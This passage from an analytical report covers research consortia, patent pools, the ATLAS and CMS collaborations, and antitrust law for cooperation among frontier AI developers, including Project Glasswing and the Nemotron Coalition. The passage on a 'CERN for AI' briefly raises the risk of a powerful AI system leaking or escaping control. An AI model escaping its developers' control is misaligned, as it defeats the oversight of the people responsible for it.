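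The members' behaviour is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. After government funding ended in 1996, members paid more than they had before. In 1999 the consortium became International SEMATECH, which had eight American and five foreign members when Flamm and Wang wrote. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. But members can profit from a research agreement whether or not their customers do. The American industry's recovery is also weak evidence, because the dollar fell and a trade agreement limited Japanese competition in the same years.

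The nearest equivalent in AI would be to avoid repeating failed experiments and to pay common suppliers for better security hardware or testing tools. Chip firms clearly benefited from the money they saved this way. AI developers might spend their savings on more capability research, which would add to the risk if the race is as dangerous as in some models.

### What made Japanese consortia work

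Finding out which consortium design works best requires comparing many consortia. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) compares about 145 of the consortia that Japan's government sponsored, formed between 1980 and 1992. Ministries brought together firms with complementary skills, paid part of the cost and pressed the firms to share all results with one another. The participants were often not direct competitors.

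Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara then compared how participants' patenting in those categories changed after the consortium began with the change at other firms that did a lot of research. Patenting rose in both groups, perhaps because ministries chose fields that were already growing or because results reached outsiders, but it rose more among participants. When Branstetter and Sakakibara compared each firm with its own earlier record in the same field, the extra gain was about 5%, measured in US patents, which Japanese firms normally sought only for their more promising inventions.

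Participants' advantage in patenting shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when half of the consortia ended, and then grew again. Before 1990, many of the patents that came directly from joint research had to go to the consortium, so a firm had reason to wait until it closed before patenting a discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms did wait, although the firms may also have needed time to build on what they had learned. In interviews, firms said they often ran a parallel private programme when the joint research looked commercially promising, and members of an AI consortium could do the same.

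To explain why some consortia did better than others, Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how similar the participants' research was. Let $F_i$ be the list of firm $i$'s patents in each technical field. The similarity of firms $i$ and $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{F_i \cdot F_j}{\sqrt{(F_i \cdot F_i)(F_j \cdot F_j)}},$$

which is 1 if they divide their patents among fields in the same proportions and 0 if they have no field in common. A firm with 30 patents in optics and 40 in chips has a similarity of 0.96 to one with 40 and 30, and of 0.6 to one that works only on optics. Greater similarity should mean that firms can learn more from each other. To measure rivalry, they counted how many of a firm's product markets each of the other participants also sold in. Research managers rated how basic each project's research was.

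Many firms joined several consortia, so the comparison is largely of how the same firm did in different consortia. The table shows some estimates as the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation) between consortia.

| Difference between consortia | Change in a participant's patenting | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More similar research | +14% | Held in every test |
| More overlap in product markets | −8% | Disappeared in stricter tests |
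| More basic research | +33% to +38% | Consistent, but from a smaller sample and managers' opinions |

Larger budgets made surprisingly little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its funding, but they had to assume that participants split each budget equally, and if that was wrong, it could have hidden an effect. Running the research centrally also made little difference.

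The leading AI developers do very similar research and sell to the same customers, so by these measures they would have a lot to learn from one another in a consortium and strong reasons to withhold what they know. The Japanese results support joint work on general methods, with each firm developing its own products. The ministries could reduce rivalry by inviting firms from different markets, but that wouldn't be possible in a consortium of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A similar study of AI would need a measure of success other than patents, because developers keep many of their best methods secret.

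*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that firms that joined consortia often spent more on research. SEMATECH, if it had any effect on its members' research spending, seems to have reduced it. Both results can be right, since the Japanese projects may have opened new lines of work while SEMATECH may have replaced work that its members were already doing.

### Patent pools

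Members of a patent pool share rights but not research. They let one another use their patents and often license them to outsiders as a package. They divide the fees by a formula, so they don't have to work out what each patent contributed to each product. Because patents are public, a firm can join a pool without revealing its internal methods.

Members of the American aircraft pool of 1917 had little choice about joining. Wright-Martin and Curtiss owned the most important patents, and Wright-Martin wanted a 5% royalty. As the United States prepared to enter the First World War, a government committee proposed a pool that would pay 1.25%. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee promised large orders to companies that cooperated and threatened to take away the patents of those that refused. Both companies agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions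 of dollars. The pool soon held nearly 200 patents, and *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* notes that the government could use them without negotiating for each one or going to court.

According to SNAC's archive catalogue entry *Manufacturers Aircraft Association*, the manufacturers owned shares in the association that ran the pool and paid it a fee for every plane. The fee was originally $200, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss until each had collected a set total. This was a simple form of persistent credit. The two firms earned money from every plane, whether or not it used their inventions, and nobody had to run anything like a removal test. The drawback was that the payments reflected the firms' bargaining power in 1917, not the later usefulness of their patents.

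Historians disagree about whether the aircraft industry needed the patent pool. The usual account is that patent disputes were holding up production. *Patent Wars Sidebar* argues that they were not, since a 5% royalty was normal and the military was already paying 18% on machine guns. If so, the pool's main effect was to make patents cheaper for the government. The argument relies on letters and prices because there was no comparable aircraft industry without a pool. The government sued the association in 1965, and the association closed in 1975.

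A later change in aviation gives better evidence about what happens when only some contributors get credit. Aircraft makers had little legal protection for the designs of airframes (the body and wings) until Congress strengthened it in 1926. *Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry* (Hanlon and Jaworski, 2022) found that innovation in airframes then increased but innovation in engines slowed, although the law on engines had not changed. An AI consortium that paid royalties for training methods but not for data or testing tools might similarly get more new methods but less data and fewer tools.

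The effect of pooling on innovation is better documented for the first American patent pool. In 1856 the inventor Elias Howe and three sewing-machine manufacturers, including Singer, settled their lawsuits against one another by combining their patents. Outsiders had to pay for a licence, at first $15 a machine. The pool lasted until 1877.

The economists Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser found in 2010 that patenting fell while the pool existed, especially among its members. To check that firms hadn't merely stopped applying for patents, they also looked at how many stitches per minute the machines could make. Improvement slowed soon after the pool formed, for both members' and outsiders' machines, and picked up again only after it ended. Their 2011 follow-up, *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation*, examined patents and new firms. The pool controlled the two-thread lockstitch, so outsiders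 turned to the chain stitch, which unravels more easily but where they were less likely to be sued. The pool seems to have made members less eager to improve their own technology while pushing newcomers towards a worse one.

This evidence comes from one industry, over a period that included the American Civil War. *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2016) studied pools in 20 industries in the 1930s, when the US government was unusually tolerant of agreements between competitors. For each additional patent in a pool, later patenting in the technologies it covered fell by 14% relative to other technologies. An earlier version of the study, *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, estimated that a pool's creation reduced patenting by 16%, and traced the fall to fields in which competitors had pooled substitutes, meaning technologies that do the same job.

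The firms in these industries chose to form pools, perhaps because they expected progress to slow anyway. Members may also have patented less partly because they no longer needed patents for lawsuits. Measurements of sewing speed make this second explanation less convincing for the sewing-machine pool, but the other 20 pools have no equivalent check.

The effect of a shared baseline depends partly on whether it pools substitutes or complements. In the three-firm example, A's and B's training methods are substitutes. If both firms belong to the consortium and every member may use either method, B gains less by beating A, because A can adopt the better method at once. A payment for each improvement could restore B's incentive, whereas the old pools mainly collected fees on finished products. A consortium that combined one firm's training method with another's security tools would be pooling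 complements, and Lampe and Moser's results give less reason to expect harm from that. The effect on outsiders would matter in both cases. There are so few frontier developers that a consortium could include nearly all of them, and a newcomer it excluded might have no good alternative technology.

### ATLAS and CMS

Two competing collaborations of physicists, ATLAS and CMS, share the Large Hadron Collider, a very expensive accelerator at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The collider sends protons around a 27-kilometre ring and makes them collide. Each collaboration has several thousand members from universities and laboratories around the world and its own large detector at a different point on the ring. Both look for the same kinds of particles. CERN runs the accelerator, and the member institutes and their national funding agencies supply most of the parts and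 money for the detectors. Institutes apply to whichever collaboration they prefer, and its members decide whether to admit them.

ATLAS and CMS can share the accelerator easily because each crossing of the beams uses up only a tiny fraction of the protons, so ATLAS's collisions take almost nothing from CMS. But an AI consortium that copied this arrangement would have to divide its chips between the teams, and each would have fewer than a single team would.

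The teams' independence is at least as important as what they share. They built their detectors around different magnets, collect their own data, write much of their own analysis software and normally keep their results from each other until they are ready to announce them. In 2012, CMS's analysts hid from themselves the part of the new data where they expected a Higgs boson signal until they had fixed their methods. On 4 July both collaborations announced a new particle, each with a signal about five standard deviations above the background expected without it. Their first published estimates of its mass were 126.0 and 125.3 gigaelectronvolts, which agreed within their margins of error. They later combined their data and in 2015 published a more precise joint figure of 125.09.

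Separate teams can check each other because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each had a 5% chance of reporting a particular false result, and their errors were independent, both would report it only once in 400 cases. But the teams use the same accelerator, some of the same simulation software and similar theories, so their errors aren't completely independent. Chance can also mislead both teams. In December 2015 each saw more pairs of photons than expected at about 750 gigaelectronvolts, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain the excess. By the following August, both teams had collected much more data and the excess had disappeared.

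Nobody has run the collider with only one large detector, so we don't know how many errors the second one prevented or whether competition made the teams work faster. A single, larger team might have saved money or built a better detector. The main argument for two detectors is that few other laboratories could check a result from the world's most powerful accelerator. Frontier models are similarly hard to check because few people outside the developer can study them closely.

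Both collaborations largely avoid deciding who contributed what when they give credit. Their papers normally list all qualified members alphabetically, including people who built the detector or maintained its software but did not work on the particular analysis. The joint paper of 2015 had more than 5,000 authors. To qualify, a newcomer usually has to do several months of technical work for the collaboration. Institutes also contribute to running costs and take turns operating the detector, so even a group that only wants to analyse the data has to share the other work.

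This recognition is a form of persistent credit. Someone who designed a component can keep signing papers after the collaboration has replaced it. The arrangement also gives people no reason to create fake identities or argue about their shares of a discovery. But the credit depends on membership and ends some time after a person leaves, even if the experiment still uses their work.

An employer can learn very little about any one physicist from a list of several thousand names. Physicists therefore rely on other signs of individual merit, such as who led a working group, who wrote the internal reports and whom the collaboration chose to present the results. Much of the competition inside each team is for these roles. The best-known prize for the discovery, the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics, went to two theorists who had helped predict the particle in 1964.

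Companies would find shared authorship much less satisfying than physicists do. A published discovery helps a physicist's career, and the teams studying the Higgs boson do not compete for customers. An AI developer that let a rival sign its papers would still want to know who could sell the resulting model. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" have to deal with this commercial rivalry and with a difference in risk. A second detector adds no danger, but two teams building the same powerful AI system could double the number of places from which it might leak or escape control. CERN's arrangement therefore suits testing AI systems better than developing them. Two teams with separate methods could examine one model under the same security rules and compare their findings only after each had reached its own conclusion.

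## What competition law allows rivals to share

Three years before American chip makers founded SEMATECH, Congress passed a law to make joint research legally safer for competitors, who feared that courts would treat it as collusion. That law is still in force in a broader form, and the European Union has a comparable exemption. Either might protect a consortium of frontier developers, but this is debatable because no court seems to have ruled on a research agreement between such companies. Lawyers can compare a proposed contract with the statutes and cases from other industries, but they can't be sure how a judge would treat an industry with so few leading firms.

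### Agreements that courts presume illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market as illegal per se, which means that a good purpose is no defense once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists. Courts judge most other agreements, including most joint research, under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

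In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead gives examples of well-meant cooperation that could break competition law. Two labs would be fixing prices if they agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both could afford safety research. They would be dividing the market if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work.

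Exchanging information is less clear-cut. Rivals who tell each other their future prices or release dates can end up acting together without agreeing to. Technical findings are usually less sensitive, but a firm that tests a rival's unreleased model also learns roughly what the rival will sell next.

Under the rule of reason, firms can't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful, even to public safety. The Supreme Court held this in 1978 when it ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. AI developers could still argue that joint testing gives customers a better product, but they would have much more trouble arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous to allow.

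The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases. Private plaintiffs can normally collect three times what they lost, so a consortium has to worry about lawsuits from customers and excluded rivals even if the government approves of it.

### The US law on joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Its definition of a joint venture covers theoretical analysis, experiments, testing of engineering techniques, building prototypes, production, and exchanging research information. Three firms working together on training methods would easily fit this definition.

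The Act leaves several activities out of the definition:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need;
- restricting how members market or distribute their products, with exceptions such as licensing inventions that the venture produced;
- restricting members' other research, or requiring them to share inventions from outside the venture, unless this is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information;
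- dividing a market.

These activities aren't automatically illegal, but they don't get the Act's protection. A consortium could therefore safely require firm A to share a training method it developed within the joint programme, but requiring A to share everything it discovers in its own laboratories would be riskier. The founders would have to define the programme broadly enough to include the methods they wanted, or pay members enough to share them voluntarily.

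Royalties raise a similar problem. If firm C owes A a share of the income from a product that uses A's method, A could learn C's sales from the payments. An independent accountant could collect the sales figures and tell A only how much it is owed, perhaps as a total that combines C's payments with other members'.

Kamien and colleagues' model favoured joint research budgets for firms that share everything. The Act would probably cover an agreement on how much to spend in a common laboratory, but not a promise to limit or expand each firm's private research. A budget limited to the joint programme is therefore legally safer, but members could easily evade it by moving work between the common laboratory and their own.

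The Act's protection also depends on a contract. Felstead points out that the Act defines joint ventures broadly enough to include informal cooperation, but guarantees the rule of reason only to those who make or perform a contract. Researchers who swap results by email, or company heads who publicly endorse one another's plans, might not qualify.

Members can gain further protection by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They have to name the parties and describe the venture's nature and aims. The government publishes a notice disclosing the consortium, but members can keep their methods secret. A plaintiff who wins a case over the notified activity can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages. If a consortium had cost its customers $200 million, it would owe them $200 million in damages instead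 of $600 million.

Because notification isn't approval, the government can still sue the consortium, and so can anyone else with a valid claim. The Act does let courts award legal fees to members who defeat an unreasonable claim. When members also produce something together, such as a model they run for customers, the limit on damages applies only if the main production facilities are in the United States and any foreign members come from countries whose competition law treats American firms fairly.

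A consortium could still lose under the rule of reason, especially if it included nearly every frontier developer. Under the Act, courts must consider competition in research as well as in products, so a plaintiff could argue that members had stopped competing with one another. Courts can also consider worldwide capacity, so an American consortium could cite its Chinese competitors.

### Guidance from US agencies

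Until recently, companies could also consult the two federal agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would presume lawful. One covered firms with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. A consortium of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would almost certainly have been too large for the 20% zone. A smaller one that left several strong rivals outside might have qualified for the research zone. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier labs much.

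The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. According to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, they encouraged businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead. In February 2026 the Justice Department announced that it and the FTC were considering new guidance, and invited comments until 24 April on subjects including information and data sharing. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No report of a draft had appeared by early December.

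Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review, a statement of how it would respond to a specific plan. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Even a favourable reply describes only its present intentions and doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead suggests that frontier labs may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would increase the uncertainty and might lead to an investigation.

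### The European exemption

EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, but Commission Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts joint research that meets certain conditions. Competitors qualify only if, when they sign the agreement, they together hold no more than 25% of the markets for the products and technologies their research could improve or replace. If they also use the results jointly, for instance by producing something together, the exemption lasts through the research and for seven years after the first resulting product goes on sale.

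The leading developers would probably exceed 25% under most definitions of the market. Their agreement could still be legal, but they would have to assess it themselves and be ready to show that it produced real benefits, gave customers a fair share of them, contained no unnecessary restrictions and left substantial competition in place. Smaller developers could use the exemption more easily.

The regulation also requires the contract to give every member full access to the final results, both for further research and for commercial use, as soon as they are available. That condition affects several of the choices that the founders of a consortium would face:

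- **Rewards.** The consortium can't reward its best contributor by keeping the final results from other members for a year. It would have to pay in some other way, such as with money or compute.
- **Royalties.** Members may charge each other for access, but not so much that the price effectively prevents it. Firm A could collect a royalty from C's branch, but it would be risky to let A set any rate it liked, as players could in Brüggemann and colleagues' word game.
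- **Existing knowledge.** If members use the results separately, each must also have access to the others' existing know-how where this is indispensable. If A's new method worked only with a secret system for filtering data, A might have to license that system too.
- **Timing.** The condition concerns final results, so separate branches could probably keep unfinished work private for a fixed period and then disclose it.

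As an exception, universities and research institutes may agree to use the results only for further research. Companies that specialise, for example with one producing and another distributing, may also limit access accordingly. But two developers that each wanted the finished method for their own general-purpose model would both need full rights to it.

Some restrictions remove the exemption from the whole agreement. Members can't fix the prices they charge outsiders, and they generally can't limit their output or sales, although they may set production targets for something they make jointly. They also can't forbid one another to do independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work has ended. The contract may stop members from pursuing the same research elsewhere while the joint work is under way. A consortium could therefore keep its members from starting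 a competing project, but would have to leave them free to continue their branches after it closed.

### From shared results to shared limits

The table applies both sets of rules to four designs for a consortium of leading developers. The entries are informed guesses, because the outcome would depend on the contract's exact terms and how a court defined the market.

| What members agree to do | United States | European Union |
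|---|---|---|
| Share all results of a joint programme | Rule of reason, with extra protection if they sign a contract and notify the agencies | Meets the access condition, but the members are probably too large for the automatic exemption |
| Share only safety work | Rule of reason, and low risk if they leave out prices and release plans | May not restrict competition at all, and is easier to justify if it does |
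| Form a closed club with early access | Usually rule of reason, but some joint refusals to deal with outsiders are illegal per se | Members need full access to joint results, and harm to excluded rivals could defeat an individual defence |
| Limit the pace of development | High risk of being illegal per se, and outside the research Act | An output limit would rule out the exemption |

If members share all results but set their budgets separately, a plaintiff could cite Kamien and colleagues' model to argue that the consortium reduced research and hurt customers. The members' best reply would be evidence that they avoided duplicating research and kept competing on products.

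Safety work has the strongest precedents. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was highly unlikely to reduce competition. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that the same reasoning applies to AI, provided that companies don't exchange prices or business plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted the sharing of cyber-threat information from antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) mentions a bipartisan Senate bill of July 2026 that would exempt the sharing of threat information between AI labs, but no other outlet seems to have confirmed it.

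Felstead thinks joint safety testing, incident reports and shared test models would probably survive an antitrust challenge even without a new exemption. The planned standards authority could also benefit from the research Act, which has guaranteed the rule of reason to organisations that set standards since 2004. But legal uncertainty can deter companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suspects that fear of antitrust scrutiny was one reason.

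### Project Glasswing's closed access

Anthropic tested the limits of safety cooperation in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a closed group of more than 40 firms early access to a model called Claude Mythos. The model had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic did not release it publicly because it feared that attackers would misuse it. The firms, including Google, Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, could use the model to find and fix flaws in important systems, and were to share what they learned.

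Madhavi Singh argues in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket* that the arrangement could violate the Sherman Act. Members could secure their products before competitors had the same chance, so Google's browser, for example, might be safer than smaller rivals when the model became public. CrowdStrike could gain a similar advantage over security firms outside the group. Singh also worries that 40 powerful companies exchanging technical data and best practices in private might start to behave alike in the market. She adds that it was unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

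Singh argues that excluding outsiders might count as a joint refusal to deal, which can be illegal per se. But a company can usually choose its own customers, so Anthropic would have a good defence if it alone decided who could use its model. The case against Glasswing would be stronger if members had helped keep their competitors out. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has also generally reserved the per se rule for boycotts by groups that have market power or control something that rivals need to compete.

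No defender of safety cooperation seems to have answered Singh directly. Brookings and Felstead both made their arguments before Glasswing existed. Their reasoning is a better answer to her point about information than to her point about access. Details of a software flaw are technical and have little to do with prices, and sharing them protects the public. But that doesn't justify giving one browser maker the tool months before another. Glasswing's defenders would have to show that each additional user made a leak or misuse more likely, and that the group was no smaller than security required.

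Singh wants the members to request a business review rather than be banned. The review could limit what they exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they use the model for. The Justice Department can act quickly when it wants to, as it did when medical suppliers asked to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic. For a research consortium, published admission criteria and an end date for early access would weaken much of her objection. SEMATECH's members eventually settled for a similarly limited head start.

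### Agreements to slow down

A joint limit on the pace of development is the hardest case because it looks like a limit on output. Felstead examines four versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would pause when tests found dangerous capabilities in a model.

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. There is little legal risk without an agreement.
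- Developers sign a contract to pause if any member's model fails. Courts might well treat this as an output restriction and condemn it without weighing its benefits.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. One firm's failure still stops another firm's work, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a better argument for the rule of reason.
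- The government requires the pause. Developers that obey don't violate antitrust law.

A voluntary promise can easily turn into an agreement. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that is close to building human-level AI. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent.

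The legal form of an agreement matters even when the effect on research is the same. In the race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, full sharing slows labs down. A court would probably judge a sharing agreement under the rule of reason, but an explicit agreement to slow down by the same amount might be illegal per se. Founders of a consortium would lose much of this legal advantage if they wrote in emails that they were sharing results in order to slow progress.

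These questions reached a court in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

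In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, the subscribers argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. The subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

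The case may depend on whether support for an idea amounts to an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that a complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement, beyond similar behaviour alone. The subscribers can point to more than that, because the companies' leaders responded to one another in public. But a general statement in favour of slowing down is much vaguer than a promise to delay a particular model. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, which means estimating how good the products would otherwise have become.

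No report of a ruling had appeared by early December. Meanwhile, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Considered by itself, the delay falls under the least risky of the four versions, and a company can lawfully decide on it alone. But if Anthropic's rivals announced similar delays, the subscribers could present the delays as evidence that the companies were carrying out an agreement.

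### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied two days later that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The subscribers' complaint cites Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. If that argument succeeds, other companies may become more reluctant to discuss antitrust risks in public.

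Officials reacted badly to the request. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought both new regulation and antitrust exemptions. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

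Antitrust experts were less hostile to cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, asked a panel how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down or coordinate new capabilities for safety. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. Another cited the engineers' case of 1978 and objected to asking judges to weigh competition against safety. At least one was open to an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without one would be a slippery slope. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or a count, so they show the range of opinion better than how common each view was.

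The guidance the panel prefers would suit a research consortium better than an agreement on pace. It could reassure firms that were already likely to win under the rule of reason. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for safety work than the debate suggests. But no agency can make an illegal output restriction legal or stop customers from suing over it. Congress would have to change the law to do that. Felstead proposes amending the research Act to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, if they are transparent, temporary and open to review.

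Existing law offers another possible route in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. No waiver or exemption of any kind had been reported by early December, and a presidential one looks unlikely. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration sees the companies' request as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors.

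## Who pays, who decides and who gets access in AI consortia

Competition law rules out some terms, such as a joint limit on output, but leaves members to negotiate most of the others: who pays, who votes, who holds merge rights, who receives the weights, and what happens when a member leaves. Besides Project Tapestry, one group of AI companies, the Nemotron Coalition, has started to build models together. The more ambitious plans for joint development have not been carried out, so they show which terms are compatible but not whether rivals would accept them.

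### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia launched the coalition on 16 March 2026 with eight AI companies: Mistral AI, Cursor, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab, Black Forest Labs, LangChain, Sarvam and Reflection AI (Nvidia, 2026). Naver, H Company, Nous Research and Prime Intellect had joined by early June, according to Prime Intellect (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not members.

Nvidia supplies the computing power. The first project is a base model that Nvidia and Mistral develop together and train on Nvidia's cloud service. The other members "may contribute" data, evaluations, research and staff, mostly for post-training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, offered evaluation data and performance requirements from real use. Prime Intellect offered its experience in turning base models into agents that work reliably. The announcement sets no minimum contribution, so a member could benefit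 from the publicity while contributing very little.

Nvidia plans to publish the model, so members and outsiders alike will be able to build on it. For the previous generation, Nemotron 3, Nvidia released the weights, data, training recipe and evaluations. The members' main advantage over outsiders is a chance to influence the model, for example by supplying tests that it should pass. Members continue to build and sell their own models. The announcement contains no promise of payment, credit or early access for them, and no voting rights, merge rights or exit terms. Nvidia owns the computers and will release the models under its own brand, so it presumably decides what goes into the models.

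The coalition had produced little by December. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reported that the largest model in the new family would have at least a trillion weights and that Nvidia had not finished training it. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027, and that cybersecurity companies had joined the coalition. It credited members with contributing data and expertise but did not specify what each had contributed.

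Nvidia vice president Kari Briski told SiliconANGLE (2026) that building frontier models was an investment "most organizations can't make alone". Nvidia can afford to give its models away because it sells chips to companies that run open models, whichever of them does best. Few other frontier developers profit when their rivals succeed.

### Will rising costs force companies to pool their money?

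In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes Nemotron as Nvidia's attempt to start a consortium with only its own money. He doubts the money will last, because Nvidia might find that Nemotron competes with its biggest customers, or those customers might design their own chips and cut into the profits that pay for it. If the models did very well, Nvidia might also prefer to keep both the chips and the weights for itself.

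Lambert expects a group of companies to eventually take over the cost of training open models. The cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, and a company with a model that good can earn more by selling access than by giving it away. Meta has already shifted its attention away from its open Llama models, and Lambert expects financial pressure to push Chinese start-ups the same way. Meanwhile, more businesses will depend on open models. He thinks many of them would pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough joined. For a $5 billion model, 50 companies would each pay $100 million. In return, they might influence decisions such as the model's size, or get early access.

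He admits his instinct is that such a consortium will fail. Training a model takes great concentration, with one team fitting every part of the system to its own needs, whereas a consortium would try to serve every possible user. He still believes economic pressure will outweigh these problems.

"Inevitable" seems too strong. Lambert's reasoning shows that many companies would like such a model to exist, but a company that paid nothing could still download it once it was released. So influence and a head start would have to be worth $100 million by themselves, and a long head start might raise the same legal problems as a closed club. Developers are also still releasing open models, and in August 2026 BNN Bloomberg described cheap Chinese models as close to the best American systems in capability.

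In the comments under Lambert's essay, one reader argued that labs with a shared model would still hoard their most important ideas, such as more efficient ways to train. Another predicted that members would race to add private improvements, leaving the shared model as only a starting point. The first worry is realistic, since firms in Japan's research consortia often ran private programmes alongside the joint work. The second is less serious, because rivals have to compete on something. But a shared model that received only second-rate ideas would fall behind the closed ones, and members would stop building on it. Nemotron partly avoids this problem by asking for things like evaluation data, since sharing them probably gives away less of a member's competitive advantage than sharing a training method.

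### Three plans for a joint frontier project

An open-model consortium would work alongside stronger private labs. Largely for safety reasons, three other proposals would move the most advanced work into a joint project that includes governments. A project with a long lead could stop to fix a dangerous model, while a company with close rivals would fall behind if it stopped.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed terms, though it presents them as a tentative first attempt. It proposes an organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The design follows Intelsat, an intergovernmental body that built a global satellite network and gave countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The nine founders would be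 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules would share another 10%. Other investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

The project would hire one or more existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than those developers would otherwise attempt. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

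Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a "CERN for AI" that would grow in four overlapping steps:

1. Members design and build chips and data centres that even a hostile government could not easily break into.
2. They test one another's models, share safety research and agree on conditions for building more powerful systems.
3. They combine computing power, staff and secret methods to develop one system or a few.
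4. They spread the benefits, for instance through remote access and weaker versions of the model.

Brundage puts pooling secret methods third because pooling them earlier could let thieves take everyone's advances at once. To build trust, one company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed.

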